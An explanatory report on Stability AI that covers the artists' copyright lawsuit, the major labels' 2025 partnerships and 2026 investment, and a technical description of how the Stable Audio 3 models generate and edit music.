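The American illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists brought the first copyright suit against makers of generative AI. By January 2026, eight named artists, including Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski, were suing Stability, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing website DeviantArt. They want to represent other artists in the same position. If they succeed, Stability could owe money to many people who have never sued it.

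The artists claim that Stability copied their pictures to train Stable Diffusion, and that the model contains those pictures in compressed form, so distributing it means distributing copies. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed both arguments to continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) quotes his view that works could be inside the model as "algorithmic or mathematical representations".

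Orrick's ruling and the High Court's later finding seem to conflict because the two judges were answering different questions. Orrick asked only whether the artists could win if their allegations were true. Smith had heard the evidence at a trial and was applying British law. The artists still have to prove that their pictures are in the model.

Orrick has since moved the hearing at which he could decide the case without a trial from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen’s copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026)). A list published on the same website in March 2026 still gave the November date, probably because nobody had updated it. The February hearing could lead to the first American decision on whether fair use covers the training of Stable Diffusion.

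## The agreements with Universal, Warner and Sony and the 2026 investment

Universal and Warner agreed in autumn 2025 to develop music tools with Stability AI. On 25 August 2026, Universal, Warner and Sony all bought shares in the company. Stability announced these deals without mentioning any permission to train models on the labels' recordings or specific payment to their artists. Two press accounts claim that the labels did grant this permission, but the accounts disagree about when.

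| | Universal, 30 October 2025 | Warner, 19 November 2025 | Series B, 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies promised | Joint research and professional music tools | Professional music tools and "new pathways for revenue" | $76 million for products, research and services |
| Music licensed | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Who gets paid | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Stability gets the cash, investors get shares |
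| Other gaps | Length of the agreement, ownership of the tools | Length of the agreement, ownership of the tools | Valuation, each investor's sum and stake |

### Universal, October 2025

On 30 October, Stability AI (2025) announced a "strategic alliance" with Universal. Stability's researchers would work with Universal's artists to learn what they needed and how they used AI, and the two companies would explore new ways of recording and composing. The findings would guide the design of "fully licensed, commercially safe" tools. Stability uses "commercially safe" for models whose output it says customers can sell without copyright risk.

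Under such an agreement, a singer signed to Universal might try an early version of a tool and complain that it ignores the key of her song. Stability's engineers could fix the fault without training a model on her records. The words "fully licensed" do not imply that Stability would train on her records. The company described its existing audio models in almost the same way, as "trained exclusively on licensed data", and it had trained those on the AudioSparx library and Creative Commons recordings.

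Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said the company would consider only AI tools whose models were "trained responsibly". Universal also said it was committed to products that credit and compensate artists, but this was a general policy, and neither Universal nor Stability explained how their alliance would pay anyone.

Universal gave much more detail about its deal with Udio, a start-up that makes whole songs from written descriptions. It had sued Udio in 2024 for training on its recordings, and it announced a settlement within a day of the Stability alliance. Universal Music Group (2025) listed a "compensatory legal settlement" and new licences for both recordings and songs. According to *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, by the American law firm Manatt, these licences should bring income to Universal's artists and songwriters. Universal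 had no pending lawsuit against Stability to settle, but if it had also granted Stability a licence that week, it would have had little reason not to announce it.

### Warner, November 2025

Warner's agreement followed less than three weeks later. Stability AI (2025) announced that the two companies would build tools that would let musicians "experiment, compose, and produce" using "ethically trained models". Carletta Higginson, Warner's chief digital officer, said the companies were laying the groundwork for "an ethical music ecosystem".

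The companies also promised "new pathways for revenue", without specifying whose. This could mean that Stability pays Warner for its artists' help, that Warner takes a share of sales, or that musicians earn more because the tools let them finish more music.

Warner also settled with Udio at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reports that the agreement covered both recordings and songs, and that Udio would use models trained on "licensed and authorized music". The next day, all three majors announced agreements with Klay Vision, a Los Angeles start-up. Semafor's *Major music studios strike licensing deals with AI firms* (2025) reports that they licensed their catalogues to Klay as training material. Warner had therefore announced three AI music deals within two days, and only the Stability deal did not include a licence.

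Ten months later, Warner's chief executive wrote that artists and songwriters would share in revenue from the more than 2 million paying subscribers of Suno, another song generator, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026). The executive expected this income to grow as other partners, including Stability, launched services that let fans "remix and interact with music they know and love".

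A remixing service for fans is a different product from the professional tools that Warner and Stability had announced. The chief executive was also describing a future service, so Warner's artists had probably earned nothing from fan remixing at Stability by September 2026.

### The $76 million round

Stability called the August 2026 investment its Series B, the usual name for a start-up's second large sale of shares. The new investors were the three majors, Electronic Arts, AMD Ventures (the chip maker's investment arm) and Pacific Alliance Ventures. Coatue, Greycroft, Kadmos Capital, Parker and Schmidt invested again. According to Paine's *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding*, Stability is believed to be the first AI company in which all three majors have bought shares directly in one funding round.

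Dina points out that Sony, unlike Universal and Warner, had no announced partnership with Stability. Sony had also been one of the fiercest opponents of unlicensed training. *Sony lays down the gauntlet on AI* (Carman and Shaw, 2024) reported that in May 2024 Sony warned 700 AI companies and streaming services not to train models on its music. Buying shares does not contradict that warning, but Sony has not publicly explained what it wants from Stability. It may be planning its own partnership, or it may not have wanted to be the only major without a stake.

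Akkaraju said the investors provided "expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists" as well as money. Credibility probably matters a lot to a company defending itself against copyright suits over its image models. A producer who worries about using AI may feel safer with a tool from a company Universal partly owns, even though Universal's stake does not make the tool's output legally safer.

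Stability announced alongside the round that Thomas Laffont, a co-founder of Coatue, had joined its board. The other members are Akkaraju, Parker, Cameron and Dana Settle, a co-founder of Greycroft. Coatue and Greycroft also invested in the 2024 rescue. None of the majors has a board seat. They may have negotiated the right to see accounts or attend meetings, but no such terms are public.

Stability did not disclose a valuation. The last estimate, from Forge, was $155 million after the rescue round. The $76 million would have bought about a third of the company if its value before the investment was still $155 million, 20 percent if it was $300 million, and 7 percent if it was $1 billion.

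The majors shared that portion with eight other named investors. If all eleven invested equally, each paid about $6.9 million, which would buy a little under 2 percent at the $300 million valuation. The real sums probably differed a lot, but under any of these valuations the three majors together own a minority of Stability, and each alone has little power over its decisions.

### How the $232 million adds up

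Stability AI says the Series B brought its total funding under Akkaraju to $232 million. The money came from two share sales and convertible notes. The company has not disclosed the amount of the notes, but it can be estimated by subtracting the share sales from the total.

| | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total since June 2024 | $232 million | Announced |
| Series B | $76 million | Announced |
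| Rescue round | About $80 million | Reported |
| Convertible notes | About $76 million | Inferred from the other three |

The notes and the Series B come to the same figure by coincidence. According to the share records, the rescue round was $78 million or $82.5 million, which would make the notes $78 million or $73.5 million, respectively. Intel's note does not belong in this sum because it dates from October 2023, before Akkaraju arrived.

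If the estimate is right, about a third of the money raised since the rescue came from loans that Stability never announced separately, and it has not named the lenders. Unconverted notes are debt, so Akkaraju's claim of "no debt" in December 2024 could be literally true only if the company issued the notes after that date.

The notes also affect how much the new shareholders own, because a sale of shares like the Series B normally converts such notes into shares. If the notes carried a 20 percent discount, $76 million of them would have become shares worth $95 million at the price the majors paid, ignoring interest. Each major's percentage would be smaller than the figures above unless the agreed valuation already allowed for those shares.

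### Did the majors license their catalogues?

24matins reported in October 2026 that the major labels had licensed their catalogues for training as part of the investment, but gave no source for this claim. It also reported that Stability had since launched three audio models and a music editor.

Stability released the Stable Audio 3 models in May, three months before it announced the investment round, so the models cannot have followed the investment. When it announced the round, it also described a plugin for music software as already available. The researchers list no catalogue from Universal, Warner or Sony among the training data.

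Interspace Music's *Stability AI Secures $76 Million Series B With All Three Majors* gives an earlier date, reporting that about a year before the funding round, Universal, Warner and Electronic Arts signed licensing agreements for new models that would use their catalogues. If so, the licences came before the models. But the companies' announcements from autumn 2025 describe joint research and development, and Electronic Arts makes games, so it has no comparable music catalogue to license. Interspace Music may have mistaken partnerships for licences.

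The trade press coverage does not suggest that the funding round included a licence either. Neither Paine nor Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* mentions one, although both publications write for readers who would consider it the main news. Stability also had a strong motive to announce a licence, because it advertises its music models as fully licensed and permission from all three majors would have been the best evidence for that claim.

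Even so, some licence may exist or be on its way. *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*, an article about Klay, reports that in talks with several AI companies, including Stability, the labels had sought payment for each play. The remixing service that Warner's chief executive expects would also need Warner's permission. If a fan replaces the drums in a famous song, the service has to use that recording, even if the model that generates the new drums was trained only on library music. A company can therefore have a licence to let people remix songs without having one to train on them.

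24matins is wrong about the order of events, and its claim about the licences remains unconfirmed. Stable Audio 3 probably did not use the majors' catalogues. If the majors have granted Stability a licence, it most likely covers products the company has not yet released.

### Suing some AI companies and investing in others

All three majors sued both Suno and Udio in 2024, and they have since taken different paths.

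| | Suno | Udio | Klay | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing in July 2026 | Settled and licensed, October 2025 | Licensed | Partner and shareholder |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Licensed | Partner and shareholder |
| Sony | Still suing in July 2026 | Sued in 2024 | Licensed | Shareholder |

The major labels accuse Suno of copying their recordings without paying. Fortune (2026) reports that Universal and Sony asked the court in the summer of 2026 to add more than 61,000 songs to their case. They said evidence from Suno showed it had trained on "millions" of their tracks, and Suno asked the court to reject the request. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so the extra songs could in theory cost Suno over $9 billion.

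Warner instead made a licence deal with Suno, which agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one with licensed music. Suno launched the new model, v6, on 9 September 2026 with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, and plans to retire its older models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Business Report's *From pirate to partner?*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, says v6 learned mainly from Warner's recordings. Suno also introduced download limits and digital watermarks, hidden signals that identify a track as AI-made.

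The lawsuit got Suno to negotiate with Warner. The majors didn't need to sue Stability, whose commercial music models used a licensed library from the start. Making Scene's *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It*, written from the viewpoint of independent musicians, explains that an AI company that uses a record company's recordings without permission is a threat to it, one that pays for them is a customer, and one that offers it shares may be an investment.

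Stability may also be useful to Universal and Sony in court, where fair use depends partly on harm to the market for the original work. If Suno argues that nobody could build a music generator with permission, the labels can answer that Stability did. They can also argue that AI companies already pay for training music, so a company that uses it without paying harms that market. Neither Universal nor Sony has given this as a reason for investing, but their lawyers have probably considered it.

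The majors would earn very little from a licensed tool, however good the licensing terms, if musicians preferred Suno's old, unlicensed model. Stability said in a statement quoted by Music Business Worldwide that licensed products had to offer a better experience than unlicensed ones. The majors' investment pays for some of the work needed to make the licensed product competitive.

The investment is also awkward for the majors, because they now own part of a company that trained its image models on pictures from the web without permission and has defended such training as fair use. Trade bodies for record companies and music publishers opposed that argument in the Thomson Reuters case. If the artists suing Stability win, the ruling could help the majors against Suno but reduce the value of their Stability shares. Nash's condition about responsible training applies to the models behind a particular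 tool, so Universal can say that it has kept to its policy, though an illustrator whose drawings were used to train Stable Diffusion might find that distinction less convincing.

### What a shareholder gets that a licensor does not

A licence pays a record company for the use of its music, while shares give it part of the value of the whole business. Suppose a label buys $7 million of Stability's shares and another company later buys Stability at three times the price per share the label paid. The label receives $21 million, a profit of $14 million, even if Stability never used any of its recordings. If a licence paid one cent per generated track, customers would have to make 1.4 billion tracks for the label to earn $14 million.

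The majors have made money from shares in a start-up before. They owned part of Spotify before it went public in 2018, and Warner sold its entire stake that year for about $500 million. But such shares can also become worthless, as Stability's nearly did in 2024, whereas a licence can require payment in advance.

Shares in Stability could partly protect the majors if AI reduces their other income. A film-maker might generate background music with Stable Audio instead of licensing a recording from Universal. Universal would lose the fee, but its shares may gain value as Stability sells more subscriptions. With a 2 percent stake, however, Universal would get only two cents of every dollar Stability gains in value, so this protection is weak unless Stability becomes very large.

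A licence gives the majors control that owning shares does not. A record company can license its music on condition that the AI company adopts safeguards, such as download limits, and can sue if the company ignores them. A small shareholder without a board seat can do little more than complain or try to sell. The partnerships probably give Universal and Warner more influence over Stability's products than their shares do, because Stability needs their artists to test its tools.

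### Consent and pay for artists and songwriters

No large organisation of artists or songwriters is known to have objected specifically to the Stability deals. The criticism comes from independent musicians and from wider disputes about AI. McEvoy's *Guilt-free AI?* (2026) describes a "mounting backlash" against music AI, to which companies have responded by talking about ethics, responsibility and transparency. The phrase "ethically trained" in Warner's announcement has no agreed meaning, so musicians cannot tell from it whether anyone will ask for their consent.

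Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA is president of CISAC, an international body for the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. AI Musicpreneur (2026) reports his complaint that creators are "not in the room" when governments discuss AI and copyright, and that AI companies do not pay them for training on their work. Governments tend to consult the large labels and publishers first. His complaint about lawmaking also fits these deals, which record companies negotiated on behalf of artists who may have had no say in them.

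Whether a major label needs an artist's consent depends on the artist's contract. Many artists transfer their recordings to the label, which can then license them fairly freely. A broad contract can cover AI training even if nobody foresaw it when the artist signed, as Anders found with AudioSparx. Songwriters have separate contracts with their publishers, so a singer cannot agree to AI training on behalf of the person who wrote the song.

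Universal's agreement with Spotify gives artists a clearer choice than its agreement with Stability. Fans can make covers and remixes only from the catalogues of "participating" artists and songwriters, who share in the value, as a Spotify executive explains in WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*. Neither Universal nor Warner has announced a similar rule for Stability. The lack of one matters less for now because Stable Audio 3 does not appear to use their recordings, but it would become important if Stability trained a model on them or launched a remixing service.

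Making a Scene also asks where the independent artist's equity is. Independent musicians got no shares through the majors' investment, although they will have to compete with the music people make with Stability's tools. On the question of ownership, Stability could reasonably reply that the majors paid for their shares and that it owes nothing to musicians whose work it has not used. That reply does not help a composer of background music who loses work to a cheaper generator.

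Artists signed to the majors have a more specific reason to worry about shares. A singer's contract might give her 20 percent of the income when her label licenses her album. She would receive $200,000 if Stability paid $1 million for a licence, but might be entitled to nothing if the label made the same amount by selling Stability shares. A label could therefore charge less for a licence in return for a good price on shares, and keep money it would otherwise have had to split with its artists. Nothing suggests that the majors did this with Stability, but artists cannot check because the terms are undisclosed.

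The labels reply that artists will benefit. Nash called artists and songwriters "the cornerstone of our business" and said Universal wanted to create new commercial opportunities for them. Higginson made a similar promise for Warner. The strongest evidence for this claim is the commitment by Warner's chief executive to share revenue from Suno, because that income already exists. The commitment does not specify how much artists will receive, and it covers payments from subscribers but not profits on shares.

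When Warner sold its Spotify stake, it credited about a quarter of the proceeds to its artists. None of the three majors is known to have promised the same for any sale of Stability shares.

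## How Stable Audio 3 generates and edits music

Stable Audio 3 makes instrumental music and sound effects from a written description. It can also replace part of an existing recording or extend one past its end. Like Stable Diffusion, it is a latent diffusion model, but its autoencoder compresses sound instead of pictures.

The family consists of four models with the same basic design.

| Model | Parameters | Longest output | Time to generate it | Graphics memory | Open weights |
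|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, music | 459 million | 2 minutes | 0.45 seconds | 2.4 GB | Yes |
| Small, sound effects | 459 million | 2 minutes | 0.45 seconds | 2.4 GB | Yes |
| Medium | 1.4 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 1.31 seconds | 6.5 GB | Yes |
| Large | 2.7 billion | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 1.80 seconds | 9.0 GB | No |

Evans and colleagues measured these times on an Nvidia H200, an expensive data-centre chip. The parameter counts cover only the diffusion model. The autoencoder adds 108 million parameters to the small models and 852 million to the other two.

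Stability built the large model for music platforms and other customers that need a lot of audio quickly, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. Customers can use it through Stability's API or its partner fal.ai, or host it themselves, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*.

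The medium model needs slightly less graphics memory than the first Stable Diffusion did, so it runs on many gaming computers. The small models don't need a graphics card. A small model made two minutes of audio in about six seconds on the main processor of a MacBook Pro M4, and in three seconds with software that also used the laptop's graphics and AI processors.

### Compressing the sound

Suppose a film-maker asks the medium model for 30 seconds of a jazz trio. A digital recording consists of samples, which are measurements of the sound wave at regular intervals. Stable Audio 3 uses 44,100 samples a second in each of two stereo channels, so the clip contains 2,646,000 samples. Removing noise from all of them at every step would be very slow.

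*SAME* (Parker, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the autoencoder that makes the task smaller. Its encoder cuts the recording into patches of 256 samples per channel. It then takes 16 patches at a time, adds one blank position and passes all 17 through a stack of transformer layers, in which each position can use information from the others. By the last layer, the added position holds a summary of the 16 patches, and the encoder keeps only that summary.

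Each summary, or frame, therefore covers 256 × 16 = 4,096 samples per channel, or 93 thousandths of a second. It consists of 256 numbers, and a second of music takes up about 10.8 frames. The 30-second clip shrinks to 323 frames, which contain about 3 percent as many numbers as the recording. The decoder expands each frame back into 16 patches and joins them into a waveform.

Stable Audio Open, the company's downloadable model from 2024, used frames half as long, with 64 numbers in each. The new autoencoder stores twice as many numbers per second but uses half as many frames. This is a good trade because the computation needed to run the diffusion model depends mainly on the number of frames.

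Frames with more numbers can be harder for a diffusion model to learn, so the researchers trained the autoencoder to produce well-organised frames. They required that a simple formula could calculate from the frames which notes were sounding and how loudness differed between left and right. They also trained a small diffusion model alongside the autoencoder and adjusted the frames to make them easier for it to learn. Another network checked whether the frames, the audio and the written description matched.

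They tested these additions by training diffusion models on different versions of the frames and measuring the results with Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which is the distance between a set of generated tracks and a set of real ones, so lower scores are better. The score was 1.061 without the additions, 0.593 after training with the small diffusion model, and 0.576 with all the additions together. An automatic rating of musical quality rose from 2.8 to 3.9. Between the last two versions, the autoencoder became slightly less accurate at reproducing recordings, which the researchers accepted in exchange for frames that were easier to generate.

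Twelve listeners also compared decoded recordings with the originals on a scale from 0 to 100. The originals scored 97.6, the larger new autoencoder 82.2, Stable Audio Open's older autoencoder 73.3 and the smaller new one 66.1. The test had only 36 valid trials and the scores varied widely, but the gap between the two new autoencoders suggests that the small models will lose some sound quality in the decoder even when they generate good frames.

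### Generating only the length the user wants

Before generating anything, the program works out how many frames it needs. For a clip of *d* seconds, the number is

L = ⌈(d + 6) × 44,100 / 4,096⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For the jazz trio, 36 × 44,100 / 4,096 is 387.6, so the program needs 388 frames. The music takes up 323 of them. The other 65 are silence, which the program can cut off afterwards. The extra six seconds prevent the music from breaking off abruptly at the edge of the sequence. At the maximum of 380 seconds, the same formula gives 4,156 frames.

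Earlier audio models of this kind always generated their maximum length. Stable Audio 2.5, the 2025 version, computed 190 seconds of audio even when a customer wanted 30, and most of the result was silence. If the medium model worked this way, it would process 4,156 frames for the jazz trio, almost 11 times as many as it needs.

The saving is even larger in attention, the part of a transformer that compares every frame with every other. Each layer makes about 150,000 comparisons (388 × 388) for 388 frames and about 17.3 million for 4,156 frames.

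On the H200, the medium model took 0.65 seconds to generate a 30-second clip and 1.31 seconds to generate the full 380 seconds, so the shorter clip saved only half the time. Steps that take the same time for any clip length probably account for much of the 0.65 seconds. With TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks more efficiently, the times fell to 0.05 and 0.43 seconds, making the shorter clip more than eight times as fast to generate. The time saved is easiest to notice on a laptop. On the MacBook's main processor, the small model made 5 seconds of audio in 0.7 seconds and two minutes of audio in about 6 seconds.

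A model has to be trained on audio of different lengths to handle them well. Giving an older model less noise to start from does not work. When Stable Audio 2.5 generated 20-second clips this way, its Fréchet audio distance (FAD), where lower is better, rose from 0.149 to 0.731.

They therefore trained Stable Audio 3 on recordings of different lengths and excluded the padding after shorter ones from the calculations. They also added an average of four seconds of silence after the music to teach the model to end cleanly.

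Long recordings needed more noise because they contain more repetition, which makes the music easier to recover from the same amount of noise. For example, a piano note held for two seconds covers about 21 frames, each with different random noise. The network can recover the note by comparing the frames, much as averaging several grainy photographs gives a clearer picture.

### From the prompt to the frames

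The film-maker might write "jazz trio, piano, double bass, brushed drums, 80 BPM". T5Gemma, a language model from Google, converts this into 256 lists of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. It pads shorter prompts and cuts off longer ones. Evans and colleagues recommend starting every music prompt with "TrackType: Music, VocalType: Instrumental", because their training descriptions used these labels and they found that adding them significantly improved results.

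The program then fills 388 frames with random numbers. The diffusion transformer, the network that removes this noise, processes all the frames together in a series of blocks. The medium model has 24 blocks, and each does four things.

- Self-attention compares the frames with one another, so that the piano at the end can fit the piano at the beginning.
- Cross-attention compares each frame with the prompt and the requested duration.
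- If the user is editing a recording, the block adds information about the parts to keep.
- A feed-forward network processes each frame separately.

The noise level and the duration also adjust the strength of the signals in every block. Besides the 388 frames, the transformer has 64 positions that hold no sound. Every frame can draw on them, so they work as a shared memory. The program discards them after the last block.

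The medium and large models use a form of attention that requires more computation. It calculates two sets of comparisons and subtracts one from the other, which cancels patterns that appear in both. The small models use ordinary attention.

### Training in three stages

Evans and colleagues trained the transformer first to remove noise, then to do so in one step, and finally to make the one-step results sound real.

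#### Flow matching

In flow matching, the researchers take the frames of a real recording, x₀, and mix them with random noise, ε:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The value t sets the amount of noise, from 0 (the clean recording) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture x_t, t and the description of the recording, and learns to predict the velocity, ε − x₀, which is the noise minus the clean recording. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction.

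For example, if one number in a frame has a true value of 0.8, the noise is −1.2 and t is 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.3. The correct velocity is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2. If the network predicted this velocity exactly, subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture would recover the original number in one step: 0.3 − 0.25 × (−2) = 0.8.

The prediction is rarely exact. When t is close to 1, the mixture contains almost no trace of the recording and could have come from thousands of different jazz trio recordings. Training on squared error pushes the network towards the average of all of them, which would not sound like good music. The program therefore moves only a short way in the predicted direction, runs the network again to get a new prediction, and repeats this, usually 50 to 100 times.

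The researchers made these paths straighter by pairing each recording in a training batch with noise that resembled it. But the base model still needed 50 steps to generate a track. It also needed guidance, a common technique that runs the network both with and without the prompt at each step, then exaggerates the difference, so each track took 100 runs of the network.

#### Distillation warmup

The second stage reduces the number of steps. A frozen copy of the base model, called the teacher, generates tracks in 15 steps with guidance. A second copy, the student, receives an unfinished track from an intermediate point in that process and learns to predict the teacher's final result in a single step. Because the teacher's tracks already include the effect of guidance, the student learns to reproduce it without running twice.

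This stage lasted only 10,000 training steps. It makes the model fast, but again trains it on squared error, which favours averages. If a snare hit could fall slightly early or slightly late, the student may put a weaker, smeared sound at both places. Its tracks have the right outline but lack detail.

#### Adversarial post-training

The last stage restores the detail. It builds on a method that Novack, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested on Stable Audio Open in *Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training*. Their version of the model made about 12 seconds of audio in 75 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, or about 7 seconds on a mobile device.

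The method uses another network, the discriminator, which learns to score how real a recording sounds. Each time, it receives a real recording and a generated one with the same prompt. The discriminator learns to widen the gap between their scores, while the generator learns to close it. The generator's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

log(1 + e^(real score − generated score))

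If the real recording scores 3 and the generated one scores 1, the loss is about 2.1. If the generated one's score rises to 4, the loss falls to about 0.3. A smeared snare drum would be easy to tell from a real one, so the generator has to produce a sharp one, even if that means picking one of the two places for it. This stage does not use the teacher, so the teacher's quality no longer limits the student's.

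A discriminator could learn to detect faults in the sound without using the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also trained it to distinguish real recordings with correct descriptions from those with wrong ones. They also rewarded the generator directly for matching the prompt, using CLAP, a network that converts text and audio into comparable lists of numbers.

### Eight steps from noise to music

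After this training, the model can turn pure noise into a track in one step, but the results are not good enough, so the program uses eight steps in a process called ping-pong sampling. At each step, the model predicts the noise-free frames. The program then mixes this prediction with fresh noise, less each time, and gives it back to the model.

If the first prediction for the jazz trio has a muddled bass line, the new noise covers much of it, and the model can replace it at the next step. Ordinary step-by-step sampling continues from the faulty result, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

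The researchers chose noise levels that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic signal-to-noise scale. Their formula sets the noise level, t, to 0.998, 0.994, 0.984, 0.958, 0.891, 0.746, 0.513, 0.274 and 0.119. Half of the eight steps start with more than 95 percent noise, when the overall shape of the music is still undecided. The last few steps mainly add detail.

The table shows the results for two-minute music tracks from the medium model. A higher CLAP score means the track matches the prompt more closely.

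| Version | Steps | FAD | CLAP score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After flow matching only | 50 | 0.143 | 0.352 | 3.87 seconds |
| After all three stages | 1 | 0.258 | 0.355 | 0.27 seconds |
| After all three stages | 8 | 0.107 | 0.390 | 0.78 seconds |

With eight steps, the finished model was five times as fast as the base model, and its output was closer to real music. Its higher CLAP score is weaker evidence of improvement, because the last training stage rewarded the model for a very similar score. That stage used a different CLAP network from the evaluation, but both networks measure the same thing and may make some of the same errors.

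After the eight steps, the decoder turns the 388 frames into sound. The program cuts off the extra six seconds, and the film-maker gets a 30-second stereo recording.

### Replacing and continuing parts of a recording

Inpainting regenerates a chosen part of a recording and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a guitarist records a one-minute piece and plays a wrong chord between 20 and 25 seconds. She marks those five seconds and writes a prompt such as "warm acoustic guitar, slow folk". The autoencoder converts her recording into frames, and the program creates a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each frame to keep and a 0 for each of the roughly 54 frames to replace.

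The program multiplies her frames by the mask, which erases the five bad seconds and leaves the rest. Each frame now has 257 numbers, 256 for the sound and one for the mask. Every block of the transformer receives this information while the model generates the piece from noise, so the new passage can start from the chord before the gap and lead into the one after it.

Continuation works the same way, except that the zeros run to the end. If the guitarist has a 15-second idea and wants a 90-second version, the mask keeps the first 15 seconds and the model generates the other 75. She could also mark two bad passages and replace both at once.

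The model learned this during normal training. In 80 percent of the examples, the mask erased everything, so the model had to generate a whole track. In 10 percent it erased between one and ten passages, and in the remaining 10 percent it erased everything after a certain point.

Evans and colleagues also provide an audio-to-audio mode, which changes a whole recording instead of a chosen part. The user supplies a recording, a prompt such as "bossa nova bassline" and a noise level. A higher noise level leaves less of the original to guide the model.

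A mask selects a span of time and cannot single out an instrument. If a drummer had played along with the guitarist, the model would also replace the drums between 20 and 25 seconds. Teaching a model to change only the guitar usually requires training recordings with each instrument on a separate track, and the researchers did not attempt this. The mask also cannot start or stop in the middle of a frame. This is rarely a problem, because even a sixteenth note at 120 beats per minute lasts 125 milliseconds, longer than one frame.

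In tests on two-minute music recordings, the researchers replaced a random passage covering 2 to 20 percent of each track. The edited recordings had an FAD of 0.046 with the medium model and 0.100 with the small one. In informal listening, the small model's transitions also sounded rougher. Replacing two passages worked about as well as replacing one. Continuation was harder, with an FAD of 0.074 for the medium model, because the model had music on only one side to guide it.

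An independent comparison in *MusicFlux* (Baoueb, Marques and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. It tested the paper's own editing model against Stable Audio 3's small music model, which was better at generating music from a prompt but worse at filling gaps in recordings. An audio language model rated how well the new passages fitted on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable Audio 3 scored 0.825, the best version of MusicFlux 0.843 and the untouched recordings 0.883.

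Baoueb and colleagues suggest that Stable Audio 3 loses information when it adds the surrounding music to each frame. The best version of MusicFlux puts the original frames next to the new ones, so attention can compare them directly. This doubles the length of the sequence, which would require a lot of computation for a six-minute track. They tested only the base version of the small model, before the last two training stages, so the medium model may do better.

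### The developers' evaluation

Evans and colleagues tested music generation on the Song Describer Dataset, a collection of recordings with human-written descriptions. They removed descriptions that were confusing or mentioned vocals or sound effects, which left 424. Each model generated a two-minute track for every description. Fourteen people also rated a sample of the results for sound quality, relevance to the prompt and musicality (whether the melodies and harmonies made sense).

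| Model | FAD | CLAP score | Sound quality | Relevance | Musicality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm 2 | 0.293 | 0.158 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 3.88 seconds |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 0.193 | 0.321 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.15 | 6.23 seconds |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.106 | 0.395 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 0.85 seconds |
| Stable Audio 3, small | 0.145 | 0.393 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.15 | 0.45 seconds |
| Stable Audio 3, medium | 0.107 | 0.390 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.15 | 0.78 seconds |
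| Stable Audio 3, large | 0.101 | 0.393 | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.30 | 0.81 seconds |

The medium and large models clearly beat DiffRhythm 2 and ACE-Step 1.5, both open-weight models from other developers. Their lead over Stable Audio 2.5 is much smaller. Automatic scores are almost the same, and listeners heard a clear improvement only in musicality. Even that result is uncertain, because the test had 14 listeners and their ratings typically varied by almost a full point. The test gives little reason to choose the large model over the medium one for a two-minute track. For musicians, the main advance is probably that they can now download a model about as good as the one Stability previously kept on its own servers.

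ACE-Step and DiffRhythm are built to make whole songs with singing, so a test limited to instrumental music left out one of their main abilities. Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet* says none of the Stable Audio 3 models produce vocals or lyrics, and calls the release a "non-starter" for anyone who needs them. Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3 Model* says the model is also not designed for speech and was trained on English descriptions.

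The researchers did not compare Stable Audio 3 with Suno or Udio. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes such a comparison for Qwen-Music, a model that makes songs with vocals. In a blind test against Suno V5.5, professional listeners favoured Qwen-Music by 50.3 percent to 49.7 percent, practically a tie. Without a similar test, the scores above can't show whether a film-maker would prefer a Stable Audio 3 track to an instrumental one from Suno.

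Quality also depends on length. The medium model's FAD was best for two-minute tracks, at 0.107, and rose to 0.163 for 20-second clips and 0.156 for 380-second tracks. The researchers think the short clips scored worse because most short training recordings were loops, while the test used excerpts from full pieces.

The CLAP score also fell from 0.390 to 0.275 at 380 seconds. Most of the long training recordings were ambient or classical music, so the model seems to associate length with those styles. Someone who asks for six minutes of punk may get something much calmer. The model therefore doesn't reliably follow prompts at its advertised maximum length.

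To test sound effects, the researchers used up to 10,491 recordings from the BBC's archive, each no longer than two minutes. They compared the models with the widest range of competitors on the 393 recordings of five seconds or less. The medium model had a Fréchet audio distance (FAD, where lower is better) of 0.369, compared with 0.580 for Woosh Flow, the best model from another developer.

Listeners heard a smaller difference, rating the medium model 3.65 for sound quality and Woosh Flow 3.45. Woosh Flow produces a narrower range of frequencies, which the researchers say hurts its FAD score more than its listener ratings. The small sound-effects model scored 3.35, below Woosh Flow, so Stability's claim to the best open-weight results depends on the measure and the model.

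### Independent tests

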